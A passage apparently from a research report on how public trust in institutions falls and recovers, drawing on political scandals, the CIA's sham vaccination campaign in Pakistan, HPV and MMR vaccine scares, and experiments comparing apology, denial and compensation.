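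Two other checks make a fluke less likely. In surveys from 1996 and 2001, the same group already trusted institutions less. And when the team added surveys from six other countries, people born in 1975 and 1976 stood out more in Italy than elsewhere, although the gap in trust in government was smaller by this measure, at about 0.3 points. Italians who came of age during the scandal probably did end up less trusting, but how much less is uncertain, and voting for the first time may have had little to do with it.

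Adults can also lose trust for years. Zoch and Wamsler (2024), in *From rally to reality*, followed 6,501 Germans from before the COVID-19 pandemic into early 2022. They averaged each person's trust in nine institutions, including the government, the courts, the police and the press, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first pandemic year, their trust rose by 0.14 points, about a third of a standard deviation. In the second year, it fell to 0.09 points below its pre-pandemic level.

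In that second year, the government and parliament were still slightly more trusted than before the pandemic, but trust in the police had fallen. *Political trust in times of crisis* (2025), from LIfBi, the German research institute that runs the panel, adds interviews from 2023. By then trust in television had recovered, and trust in social media was higher than before the pandemic. Trust in the police and in print media had still not returned to its old level.

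The institute suggests that Germans came to resent how the police enforced curfews and limits on meeting other people. That is plausible, but everyone in Germany lived through the pandemic, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. The police were not caught in any particular deception or error, but enforcing unpopular rules for two years may have been enough to reduce trust in them.

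#### How a loss can be both brief and lasting

The Spanish drop faded within months and the Italian one apparently lasted 25 years, but the findings are compatible because they concern different groups. The Spanish figure is an average over all adults, most of whom settled their opinion of politicians long ago. The Italian figure measures how much less one small group trusts institutions than everyone else.

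When a small group permanently loses trust, the national average hardly changes. People born in two particular years make up about 3% of adults. If they trust the government 0.84 points less for the rest of their lives and everyone else recovers fully, the average ends up less than 0.03 points lower. An ordinary poll could not detect that, so trust would appear to have recovered. Lasting changes in different groups can also cancel out in the average. In Britain, average trust was returning to its earlier level some years after the Brexit referendum, but it had become considerably higher among people who wanted to leave the EU and lower among people who wanted to stay.

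Young people matter most to a vaccine programme because they are the next parents. Someone who is 18 during a safety scare may not decide about a child's vaccines for another ten years. If young people do stay distrustful, coverage could recover after a scare and then slip again a decade later, when few people would blame the scare. Nobody seems to have tested this, though researchers could do so in the Philippines in a few years.

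### Deception in medicine

#### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To get proof, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know the purpose, and the Pakistani health authorities had not agreed to the campaign. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long opposed vaccination, then told people that vaccinators were spies and that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

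*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured how news of the ruse affected vaccination. It used records for 18,795 young children in 115 districts and counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. Pakistani parents usually decide about the polio vaccine in a baby's first three months, so parents of children born after July 2011 decided knowing about the ruse, while most parents of children born a few months earlier had already decided.

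A simple comparison of older and younger children would also reflect anything else that changed in Pakistan that year. So the two economists checked whether vaccination fell more in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages. A change that affected every district equally would not explain a larger fall in those districts.

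Vaccination fell more in those districts. The share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, and the shares with a first measles dose and a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough each fell by 5.4 points. These declines were 12% to 20% of the average rate. The difference between districts with very high and very low Islamist support was 23% to 39%.

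For two of the three vaccines, the fall was about three points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines would sterilise girls in particular. Officials had held as many vaccination drives in the affected districts as elsewhere, so parents were probably refusing vaccines that were on offer. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor and more likely to see a spiritual healer or a homeopath.

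It is hard to say how much of this the CIA caused and how much the Taliban did. In the districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates looked much the same before and after the revelation, although mainstream news had covered it widely. The fall was concentrated where many people did not follow or trust mainstream media. These people tend to get their news from religious leaders or by word of mouth. Learning about the deception was apparently not enough to stop most parents from vaccinating. The deception mattered where an organised group was ready to use it, because it confirmed one of that group's accusations. In their summary of the research, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also conclude that motivated groups can magnify the damage from such an event.

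The effect on new parents began to fade after about a year. Children born after the middle of 2012 had a smaller gap, perhaps because vaccination teams had started working with religious leaders. The children born in the first year never caught up. The lost doses also led to more polio. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support went with about 0.8 more cases per district in a year, an increase of 93% over the average.

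Pakistan's vaccination programme lost trust because of a deception it had no part in. A health agency would be in a similar position if outsiders secretly manipulated a chatbot that delivers its advice. The parents' reaction was partly reasonable, because they could not inspect a vaccinator's motives and had just learned that at least one team had been working for a foreign spy agency. But the polio vaccine was as safe as before, and children whose parents refused it were at greater risk.

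#### The Tuskegee study

The best-known deception in American medicine, the Tuskegee study, lasted forty years. The federal government ran the study in Alabama, where researchers tracked syphilis in hundreds of Black men and left them untreated even when an effective treatment was available. The public learned of it in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker tried to measure how the news affected other Black men in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*. They combined three comparisons: older Black men with other groups of Americans, the years before 1972 with the years after, and places near the study's victims with places further away. If the news frightened Black men away from doctors, the change after 1972 should be largest among older Black men close to Tuskegee.

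They found that pattern in distrust of medicine, doctor visits, hospital stays and deaths. They estimated that the revelation reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the life expectancy gap between Black and white men in 1980. In an early draft, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) also reported that Black women and veterans seemed less affected, and suggested that this was because they had more experience of medical care. Someone who already knows a good doctor has some reason to keep trusting doctors after such news.

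This result has become a standard example of the harm that lost trust can do, but it is disputed. Robert Kaestner reanalysed the question in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (Econ Journal Watch, 2024). He accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black Americans distrust doctors, but concludes that the theory behind the estimate lacks support, the statistical methods were faulty and there is no credible evidence of additional deaths among Black men.

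The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. A year and a half is a lot of life for a whole population to lose within eight years because of a news story, even a terrible one. Anything else that harmed older Black men near Tuskegee after 1972 but spared the other groups would also look like an effect of the revelation. The news probably increased distrust, but it is much less certain that it shortened lives by anything like this amount.

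French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa may also have had a very long effect. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite work by Lowes and Montero that found worse long-run health in the places the campaigns reached. But a colonial medical campaign differs from both a lie and an honest mistake, so this case doesn't help much in separating the effects of deception from those of error.

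### Is deception worse than error?

Many people would expect the public to forgive a mistake sooner than a lie. Researchers call harm done by error or lack of skill a competence failure, and harm done by deception, concealment or serving hidden interests an integrity failure. The expectation makes sense in theory, because a doctor who misreads one scan may still be good at everything else, while one who lies about a scan could be lying about all of them.

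The cases in this table can't confirm it. They include Dengvaxia, the dengue vaccine that made later infections more severe in some Filipino children.

| Episode | Kind of failure | What researchers measured | Loss | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bárcenas accounts, Spain | integrity | trust in politicians, 0 to 10 | about 0.5 points | much smaller within about three months |
| Selmayr promotion, EU | integrity | trust in the Commission, 1 to 7 | 0.2 to 0.3 points among the fully aware | unchanged after three months |
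| "Clean Hands", Italy | integrity | trust in political institutions, 0 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.8 points, in two birth years | still present after 25 years |
| Sham campaign, Pakistan | integrity | vaccination of young children | 5 to 6 percentage points per standard deviation of Islamist support | smaller for children born after about a year |
| Tuskegee study, US | integrity | life expectancy at 45 | up to 1.5 years, disputed | measured against the gap in 1980 |
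| Dengvaxia, Philippines | mainly competence | strong agreement that vaccines are safe | 61 percentage points | roughly 62% recovered by the end of 2019 |

Among the integrity failures alone, the shortest effect mostly faded within a few months and the longest apparently lasted 25 years. With that much variation inside one category, a handful of cases could reveal a difference between integrity failures and errors only if it were enormous. The one case that was mainly an error also does not fit the expectation that deception is worse. Confidence in vaccines fell very far in the Philippines, and more than a third of the loss remained about two years later, whereas most of Spaniards' anger about the Bárcenas accounts faded much sooner.

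That comparison is also unfair. A Spanish voter who read about the accounts had lost nothing personally, while a Filipino parent had a vaccinated child at home and couldn't find out whether the child was in danger. How severe the harm was may matter more than whether anyone lied. A half-point fall in an average rating, a fall in the share of people who strongly agree with a statement and a fall in vaccinations also have no common scale, and a person can move from "strongly agree" to "tend to agree" without changing much else. Researchers also followed the cases for very different lengths of time, and nobody asked the Dutch panel about Selmayr 25 years later.

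The evidence is mixed on whether deception damages trust more broadly than error, even if the damage doesn't last longer. In Pakistan, a ruse involving a hepatitis B vaccine reduced vaccination against polio and measles and put some parents off doctors altogether. But the trouble with Dengvaxia in the Philippines also reduced confidence in vaccines in general, and the Selmayr affair, a failure of integrity, did little damage to trust beyond the Commission. In both Pakistan and the Philippines, people with their own political aims kept drawing attention to the story, which might explain why the damage spread.

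It is plausible but unproven that deception damages trust in real institutions more than error does. A proper test would compare an honest mistake with a deception that came from the same kind of institution, did the same harm and got the same publicity. There are no such pairs in the historical record. Psychologists can create them in experiments, including those on apologies, but with invented companies and small stakes.

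Error and deception are also hard to separate in practice, because an institution can turn an error into a deception by hiding it. If a clinic's chatbot mistakenly told patients to ignore a dangerous symptom, and the clinic knew about the fault for months but said nothing, its patients would have good reason to doubt everything else it tells them.

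## Which responses brought vaccine programmes back after a collapse?

Several vaccine programmes have lost at least half their coverage within a few years, and most later regained much of it. The best-documented cases concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and several other cancers. Girls usually get the vaccine around age 12, decades before a cancer would be likely to appear, so their parents weigh a distant disease against a frightening story in the current news.

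*Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Colombia, Brazil, India and Mongolia. In all seven, people blamed illnesses or deaths on the vaccine, and investigators later found that it was not the cause. Unlike Dengvaxia, which could harm some children, the HPV vaccine was safe, so girls were better off when their frightened parents accepted it again.

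Experts from each country described the scare, the response and the recovery. All had some involvement in their country's HPV programme, so they may remember its campaigns as more effective than they were. The coverage figures are more reliable because most come from the World Health Organization (WHO).

### How much coverage returned

These figures make it possible to work out the recovered share for five places. They count girls who had received at least one dose.

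| Place | Before the scare | Lowest | 2024 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% | 88% |
| Ireland | 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% | 60% |
| Colombia | 98% | 6% (2016) | 60% | 59% |
| Japan | about 75% | 0% (2015) | 39% | 52% |
| Acre, Brazil | 100% | 42% (2023) | 46% | 7% |

Some of the numbers are uncertain, though not enough to change the ranking. Ellingson and colleagues put Colombia's lowest coverage at 6% in a table, but at 14% and "less than 20%" in their text. If the 14% figure is right, Colombia's recovered share would be 55%. For Acre, a state in the Brazilian Amazon, they give the later figure as 46% in one place and 48% in another. Using 48% would raise the recovered share to 10%. They also describe Denmark as back to its earlier level by 2025, though the 2024 figure is still six points below that level.

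India and Mongolia have no comparable figure because they stopped vaccinating before the vaccine was in national use. India suspended a demonstration project in 2010 after four girls in it died of causes that included poisoning and drowning. The country launched a national programme only in February 2026. Mongolia halted a pilot in 2012 and tried again in 2024.

### Denmark

Denmark has offered the HPV vaccine free through family doctors since 2009. In February 2013 newspapers began to report serious side effects, and some suggested that doctors who had promoted the vaccine had conflicts of interest. In March 2015 TV2 broadcast a documentary about young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill. It also suggested that the health authorities had not been open about the risks. Danish media published 1,329 negative articles about the vaccine that year, up from 140 the year before.

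*Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* (Suppli, Hansen and colleagues, 2018) shows that reports of suspected side effects rose too, from 95 in 2012 to 821 in 2015. By the end of 2015, European regulators, a WHO safety committee and the Danish health board had reviewed the evidence and continued to support the vaccine. Parents still did not return, and in 2016 only 25% of girls started vaccination in the year they turned 12, down from 75% before the scare.

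Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020) say in *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark* that the authorities were slow to respond, relied on dry scientific information and had no presence on social media, where the vaccine's opponents were active.

The authorities then hired consultants, who ran surveys and focus groups. The consultants concluded that 14% of people were unwilling to have their children vaccinated and would be hard to persuade, while another 34% were hesitant. The campaign therefore targeted hesitant mothers of girls aged 10 to 14. The Danish Health Agency, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association organised it together, and it ran from May 2017 to February 2019. They set up a website and a Facebook page, held town hall meetings, sent material to doctors and published the stories of women who had had cervical cancer or its early stages. Parliament's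 health committee paid for the campaign, although the committee's chair had voiced great concern about the vaccine in 2015.

Hansen and colleagues measured the fall and recovery using national records on all 328,779 girls in Denmark born between 1997 and 2006. They counted first doses monthly, adjusted for season and age, and compared each period with the years before February 2013. Uptake fell to 83.6% of its earlier level after the first newspaper stories and to 49.6% after the documentary. During the campaign it rose to 109.2%, with a margin of error from 90% to 132%.

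The figure can exceed 100% because older girls who had missed the vaccine were catching up alongside the 12-year-olds. But only 46% of the girls who turned 12 in 2018 started vaccination that year. In February 2019, about 26,000 girls who would normally have had the vaccine still hadn't, down from 36,000 when the campaign began. Hansen and colleagues estimate that these missed vaccinations could eventually lead to more than 180 cases of cervical cancer and 45 deaths.

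The Danish records follow the same birth years over time, so they can show whether frightened parents changed their minds, which the vaccine confidence surveys could not. Many families who held back at the height of the scare later started vaccinating their daughters. Among girls born in 2003, 30% started vaccination in 2015, 17% in 2016, 20% in 2017 and 13% in 2018, for a total of 80%.

### Ireland

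Irish schools have offered the vaccine since 2010, and 86.9% of eligible girls completed the course in the 2014–15 school year. In 2015 groups of parents began to claim on social media that the vaccine had harmed their daughters. The health service did not use social media at the time, so few people contradicted them there. That December a national television station broadcast *Cervical Cancer Vaccine – Is It Safe?*, which reused footage from the Danish documentary. One of the parent groups exchanged speakers with similar groups in Denmark and Japan.

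The Irish Times, citing the health service, reported that the share of girls completing the course fell to 72.3% in 2015–16 and the share starting it fell to about 50% the following autumn. Officials had set up a steering group of concerned organisations in early 2016. They also offered the vaccine again to girls who had missed it, which raised the share starting the course in 2016–17 to 55.8%.

The campaign grew in the summer of 2017, when the Irish Cancer Society launched an alliance of more than 35 health, women's and children's organisations. Vaccines Today's *How Ireland rescued falling HPV vaccination rates* (2018) reports that the health service also redesigned its consent forms, made videos with vaccinated girls, wrote fact sheets for teachers and pharmacists, and trained the doctors and nurses whom parents were likely to ask. The alliance kept to a few simple messages, including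 that 40 women would die because parents had opted out. First-dose uptake rose to about 61.7% in 2017–18.

Laura Brennan, who had cervical cancer, became the best-known advocate of the vaccine. Her death in 2019, at 26, made international news.

Officials also changed how they asked for consent. They consulted parents and others involved, and found that parents wanted time to look into the vaccine. Schools now send a leaflet home in April, and the vaccination teams come in September or October, so parents have the summer to read and talk to a doctor. This seems a sensible response to parents' dependence on experts, since most can find a doctor they trust if they have a few months.

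### Japan

Japan began paying for the HPV vaccine in 2010, and 70% to 80% of eligible girls received it. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenage girl who had difficulty walking and doing maths after her vaccination. A victims' committee formed the same month, supported by parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread on television and online. In April the government added the vaccine to the national programme. In May an official committee examined the reported cases and found no sign of a safety problem, but in June it suspended the government's active recommendation of the vaccine.

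The official reason, according to *On the Status of HPV Vaccination* (Japan's health ministry, 2025), was that the committee could not rule out that the vaccine had caused lasting pain in some girls and wanted to know how often this happened before anyone encouraged others to have it. The vaccine stayed in the programme and remained free.

HPV vaccination in Japan almost stopped. According to the ministry's *On the HPV Vaccine* (2026), the number of first doses fell from 98,656 in the fiscal year that began in April 2013 to 3,895 the next year and 1,834 in 2016. In *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) calculated that about 72% of girls born between 1994 and 1999 had received the vaccine, compared with 0.84% of those born in 2002.

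When a health ministry offers a vaccine free but will not recommend it, a reasonable parent may suspect that officials know of a problem with it. Denmark had a similar scare but kept recommending the vaccine, and vaccination coverage there never fell below 47%. Japan and Denmark differ in many other ways, and the Japanese news reports alone would have done some damage. But it is hard to explain why Japan's coverage fell to almost nothing if suspending the recommendation played no part.

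A short pause to check the reports was defensible. But in December 2013 the committee concluded that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms, which removed the stated reason for the pause. It classed the symptoms as a "functional somatic syndrome", which newspapers reported as telling the girls it was all in their heads. After the outcry, the committee left the suspension in place. Over the following years, reviewers repeatedly cleared the vaccine, but public pressure stopped the ministry from acting on their findings. In 2015 the WHO's vaccine safety committee warned that "policy decisions based on weak evidence" could do real harm. Researchers have since estimated that the fall in vaccination will lead to about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

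The recovery began in 2020, when the ministry advised local governments to mail information to eligible girls. First doses rose from 17,297 in fiscal 2019 to 83,735 in 2020 and 198,474 in 2021. In April 2022, almost nine years after suspending its recommendation, the ministry reinstated it and began three years of free catch-up vaccination for women who had missed out. In fiscal 2024, the last of those years, women and girls received more than 1.5 million first doses.

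That final surge probably had little to do with trust. Asami Yagi's *Cumulative HPV Vaccination Coverage to the End of Fiscal 2025* (2026) reports that about 8% of women born in 2001 had their first dose in each of the first two catch-up years, and 25% in the last. Trust is unlikely to have grown that much within a year. More likely, many of these women had been willing for some time and acted when the free offer was about to end.

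Coverage among women born from 2001 to 2003 is now 43% to 46%. Most of them had the vaccine in their late teens or twenties, when they may already have caught the virus. Results have been better among girls who were still at school. Yagi and colleagues had forecast that coverage among girls who became eligible in 2022 or later would level off at about 43% if uptake stayed at its 2022 level. The oldest of these girls had reached that figure by March 2026, with a year of eligibility left. The City of Sapporo's *Cumulative First-Dose HPV Vaccination Coverage by Age* puts national coverage among girls born in 2009 at 55% by the same date. Measured by birth year, coverage in Japan fell from 72% to 0.84% and has risen back to 55%, regaining about three-quarters of the loss. This is more encouraging than the 52% in the table, partly because the data are more recent.

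### Colombia and Brazil

In 2014 girls in El Carmen de Bolívar, a small town near Colombia's Caribbean coast, began to faint and struggle for breath. The number of cases grew as reporters, politicians and health officials visited, and eventually passed 500. In February 2015 the national health institute concluded that the cause was psychological. Doctors call this mass psychogenic illness, in which fear spreads real symptoms through a group without a physical cause.

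The government then asked medical societies to vouch for the vaccine, and more than 5,000 health workers took an online course on vaccine safety. But the government did not meet international experts to plan a response to vaccine hesitancy until November 2018. Colombia has regained more than half of a huge loss, although it had no communication plan when the scare began.

Brazil had two such outbreaks in 2014, and they ended differently. In Bertioga, in the state of São Paulo, eleven girls reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs. Neurologists and psychiatrists investigated promptly and found that the vaccine was not responsible, and all the girls soon recovered. The national media sensationalised the story at first but later stressed that the vaccine was safe. The episode did no lasting harm to vaccination coverage in the state, which was above the national rate by 2023.

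In Acre, dozens of girls had similar symptoms, often after watching videos of other girls with them. Nobody filed an official report until 2018, and the health ministry did not order an investigation until 2019. Psychiatrists then diagnosed mass psychogenic illness, but the mothers did not accept this and most of the girls refused treatment. The ministry ran no campaign. As late as 2023, some health workers in Acre were unsure whether the vaccine was safe and preferred not to recommend it. Coverage fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023.

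Both states had the same vaccine and the same national ministry, so this comparison is better than most. It is still imperfect because the outbreak in Acre was larger and some doctors there claimed that the vaccine contained heavy metals.

### Did the campaigns cause the recoveries?

The timing in Denmark is consistent with the campaign having worked. First doses rose from about 15,000 in 2016 to 31,000 in 2017, when the campaign began, and to 37,000 in 2018. But the campaign covered the whole country at once, so there was no region without it for comparison.

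Other things changed during the campaign. In November 2017 Denmark switched to a new vaccine that protects against more types of the virus. Vaccinations dropped in October and surged in November, which suggests that parents had waited for it. Negative media coverage was also fading. Suppli and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of media coverage and vaccination before July 2013, but a correlation of −0.52 from then on. Even if this correlation were entirely causal, media coverage would explain only about a quarter of the variation in vaccination. Hansen and colleagues note that the campaign may have improved the coverage, since its organisers were trying to influence journalists. If so, treating the calmer coverage as a separate cause would understate the campaign's effect.

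The best evidence that a response matters comes from places where authorities did little. Vaccination in Japan stayed close to zero for six years and rose when the letters went out. In Acre, coverage was at its lowest nine years after the first girls fell ill. Scares evidently don't always fade by themselves, which is a good reason to think the Danish and Irish authorities were right to act, but it isn't evidence about which of their many measures worked. If Denmark had started its campaign a year earlier in some regions than in others, researchers could have measured its effect fairly well.

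### Speed, coalitions, messages and media

Ellingson and colleagues conclude that vaccine programmes should respond within days, build a broad coalition, emphasise cancer prevention and use both traditional and social media. Their own cases support some of these recommendations only weakly, though all four sound sensible.

The speed of the response did not predict how much coverage came back. Ireland set up its steering group within months of the documentary and regained 60% of its loss, while Denmark began its campaign four years after the first critical stories and regained 88%. A quick response may be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. São Paulo is one example and Britain is another. When a girl in Britain died of an unrelated cause after her HPV vaccination, officials moved fast to calm the public. Ellingson and colleagues left Britain out because coverage there never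 fell, and so lost one of the best tests of their own advice.

Speed also helps only if the decision is right. The Japanese committee suspended the recommendation about three months after the first newspaper story, and the suspension did more harm than anything else the seven governments did. An institution can't honestly declare a vaccine safe before anyone has looked at the cases. In São Paulo, specialists investigated quickly, which gave officials accurate findings to report.

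There is a good argument for coalitions, because a cancer charity or a family doctor can vouch for the vaccine without defending their own conduct. The Danish documentary attacked the health authorities' integrity by accusing them of hiding harm, so a denial from them would carry little weight. But Ireland's recovery was no larger than Denmark's, although its campaign had more than 35 partners and Denmark's had three main ones. Mongolia trained doctors and teachers and ran a nationwide campaign before its relaunch in 2024, but first-dose coverage reached only 22%. By April 2025, after more work, it had risen to 37%.

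The advice to talk about cancer has some support from experiments. *Communicating science-based messages on vaccines* (Anderson, 2017) describes two American studies in which people read official corrections of myths about the flu and MMR vaccines. The corrections reduced belief in the myths, but they also increased worries about safety and made people less willing to vaccinate. The studies measured people's intentions, not their behaviour. If the effect is real, a campaign that keeps denying a side effect may remind parents to worry about it.

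Survivors' stories avoid that problem, and they counter one kind of vivid story with another. They may well have been the most persuasive part of the Danish and Irish campaigns, though nobody has tested this. But Laura Brennan's illness was not evidence about whether the vaccine causes chronic pain. Her story could have persuaded just as many people to get vaccinated if the vaccine had been dangerous, and it did good because large studies had already found the vaccine safe.

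The Danish and Irish health services learned to use Facebook after leaving it to their opponents. They changed so much else at the same time that no one can say how much this contributed to the recovery.

Ellingson and colleagues looked for lessons other than policy changes, so they say little about the practical measures that have some of the clearest results. In Ireland, offering the vaccine a second time raised uptake by about six points within one school year. In Japan, letters went out before any change in the official recommendation, and a deadline brought in more women than the previous two years of free vaccination combined. *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* also cites an Osaka study that linked uptake to a neighbourhood's wealth and its access to clinics. Some people who seem to have lost trust may only need an easier way to get vaccinated.

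### The British MMR scare

The scare over the MMR vaccine in Britain lasted much longer. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper, later exposed as fraudulent, that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives yearly coverage among two-year-olds in England up to 2002–03. Government figures in *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013) and BBC News' *Childhood MMR vaccination rates fall* continue the series, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026) has the latest figures.

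| Year | MMR coverage at age two, England |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 91.9% |
| 1997–98 | 90.8% |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% |
| 2012–13 | 92.3% |
| 2013–14 | 92.7% |
| 2016–17 | 91.6% |
| 2025–26 | 87.9% |

MMR coverage fell by 12 points in all, far less than HPV coverage did in Denmark or Japan. More than half of the fall came after 2000–01, and coverage then took about nine more years to return to its old level. Officials surveyed parents regularly and found that conflicting news reports had confused many of the parents. Parents said they wanted the facts, so the officials produced leaflets and posters called *MMR: the facts*. They also addressed the fear that a triple vaccine was too much for a baby's immune system. Joanne Yarwood, who led the information team, told Anderson that rebuilding parents' confidence took more than ten years.

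By 2013–14, MMR coverage at age two in England was slightly higher than before the collapse, but the children who had missed the vaccine were still unprotected. Coverage at age two recovers when new parents accept the vaccine, even if nobody reaches the older children who missed it. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* attributes a steep rise in measles in 2013 to adolescents who had gone without MMR between 1998 and 2003. Officials announced the highest coverage on record that same year.

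Coverage has since fallen by almost five points, so it has now regained 67% of what it had lost by the low of 2003–04. Practical obstacles, rather than the old scare, probably explain part of the decline. In the most deprived areas of England, 84.3% of two-year-olds have had a first dose, compared with 91.0% in the least deprived. Across the country, the figure rises to 92.1% among five-year-olds, partly because of catch-up campaigns. Many parents who are late with the vaccine are therefore not refusing it.

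## What do apologies, inquiries and reforms achieve?

In most of the vaccine scares, health agencies were defending a safe vaccine. An institution that has made a serious mistake or deceived people is in a harder position, because the accusation is true. It can apologise, deny wrongdoing, pay compensation, open an inquiry or change how it works. Psychologists have tested apologies and denials in many experiments, but there is much less evidence on inquiries and reforms.

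### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). They showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The interviewer says that people at the accountant's last firm accuse her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions they say she did not know the tax rules well enough, and in others that she did it on purpose. She either admits it, apologises and promises that it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics. The students then rated her without knowing whether the accusation was true.

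In a second experiment, another 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board, which found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, truth unknown | Willingness to hire, truth unknown | Integrity, found guilty | Willingness to hire, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
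| Lack of skill | apology | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Lack of skill | denial | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Cheating | apology | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Cheating | denial | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

When students did not know whether an accusation was true, an apology worked better than a denial if the accusation was a lack of skill, and a denial worked better if it was cheating. The difference was largest in how honest the accused woman seemed to them.

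Neither apology nor denial restored trust completely. In a pilot study, other students rated the accountant just before and just after they heard the accusation. When she was accused of cheating, their willingness to hire her fell from 4.8 to 2.0. Denial regained about 86% of that loss and apology about 55%. When she was accused of lacking skill, apology regained about 64% of the loss and denial about 48%. These percentages are rough because they compare different groups of students.

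Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how much people infer from a single act. Even a good surgeon can botch an operation on a bad day, but a bad surgeon can't perform a brilliant one, so one failure is weak evidence about skill and one success is strong evidence. The reverse holds for honesty, because people assume that an honest person never cheats and that a dishonest person behaves well when someone is watching. They therefore give a lot of weight to one lie and little to good behaviour afterwards. An apology is both an admission of guilt and a promise to do better. People give more weight to the promise after a lapse of skill, and more to the admission after a lie.

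*Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups* (Kim, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern when groups judged the accused person together. Groups were generally harder to win back than individuals, apparently because of the arguments their members shared. The gap disappeared when the response suited the failure. This may matter in a health scare, since frightened parents often talk to other parents.

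### Companies accused of wrongdoing

Experiments with organisations are more useful for understanding institutions such as hospitals than a video of an accountant. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read two newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company. The first reported allegations that Renergi had bribed foreign officials. Some students read that these were unproven, while others saw a still from hidden-camera footage of an official taking a bribe. In the second, the company either apologised or denied everything.

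Students rated the company's integrity higher after a denial than after an apology, whether the evidence was weak (3.6 versus 2.4 out of 7) or strong (3.2 versus 2.4). The researchers had expected this result when the evidence was weak, but they had expected apology to do better when it was strong.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. With strong evidence, denial did better only on integrity and benevolence. It made no clear difference to the company's perceived ability or to students' willingness to rely on it, the measure closest to institutional trust. Students also rated the strength of the "strong" evidence at only 4.8 out of 7 on average. Fuoli and colleagues suggest that Swedes may find it hard to believe that a Swedish company pays bribes. Many of the students probably thought the denial might be true.

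Fuoli and colleagues cite eight earlier experiments on corporate crises. In six, apology did more for the company's image than denial, and in the other two there was no difference. But most of those crises were accidents or faulty products, so the results fit the idea that apology works better after a competence failure.

An apology can also raise and lower trust at the same time. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018) report an experiment with 368 people in which an organisation responded to an ethical failure with an apology, an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. The apology increased trust because people found it more credible, but it also reduced trust because it made the organisation seem more responsible for the failure. The net effect probably depends on whether people already blame the organisation, since a hospital that everyone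 knows is to blame loses little by admitting it.

### Why a guilty institution should not deny it

These experiments compare an organisation that has confessed with one that denies the charge and may be innocent, and it is reasonable to trust the second more. A guilty organisation benefits from denial only while people don't know the truth, so the experiments don't show that it should deny everything.

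In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, students who learned the truth were much less willing to hire a cheat who had denied cheating than one who had apologised. But they rated the two about equally honest, perhaps because both ratings were already very low. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise false denials so little.

False denial did the most harm after an honest mistake. When the board found the accountant guilty of a lack of skill, students rated her integrity at 4.6 if she had apologised. If she had denied the accusation, they rated it at 2.6, the same as for an accountant who had admitted cheating on purpose, because the lie had turned a failure of competence into one of integrity. The board's ruling probably exaggerated this effect a little by using the word "malfeasance" even when the accusation was only a lack of skill, but students who had seen her apologise read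 the same ruling. A health agency that hides an error risks the same result, and journalists and whistleblowers may have years to expose it.

Denial works well when it is true. Students were most willing to hire the accountant when she had denied cheating and the board then cleared her (5.7), and less willing when she had apologised for cheating she had not done (4.4). A health agency therefore shouldn't apologise for harm its vaccine did not cause, even to calm people down.

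The participants also had nothing at stake and gave their ratings within minutes. Fuoli and colleagues say their results concern only the short term and are not a guide for companies. Even an undiscovered lie would be bad for the public, who would go on relying on an institution that does not deserve their trust.

Kim and colleagues told all the students in their study about the same false tax return and varied only the explanation for it. An institution that has deceived people can therefore also gain by calling the deception a mistake, which is a good reason to let someone else investigate.

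### Compensation

Compensation also seems to help restore trust after incompetence but not after dishonesty. In the first of two experiments in *Is Trust for Sale?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2015), 141 Americans read about someone who had cost another person $100 and then paid back nothing, $100 or $150. When the cause was incompetence, trust averaged 3.0 out of 7 without compensation and 5.0 with full compensation. The extra $50 made no clear difference. When the cause was dishonesty, average trust stayed below 2 whatever the person paid.

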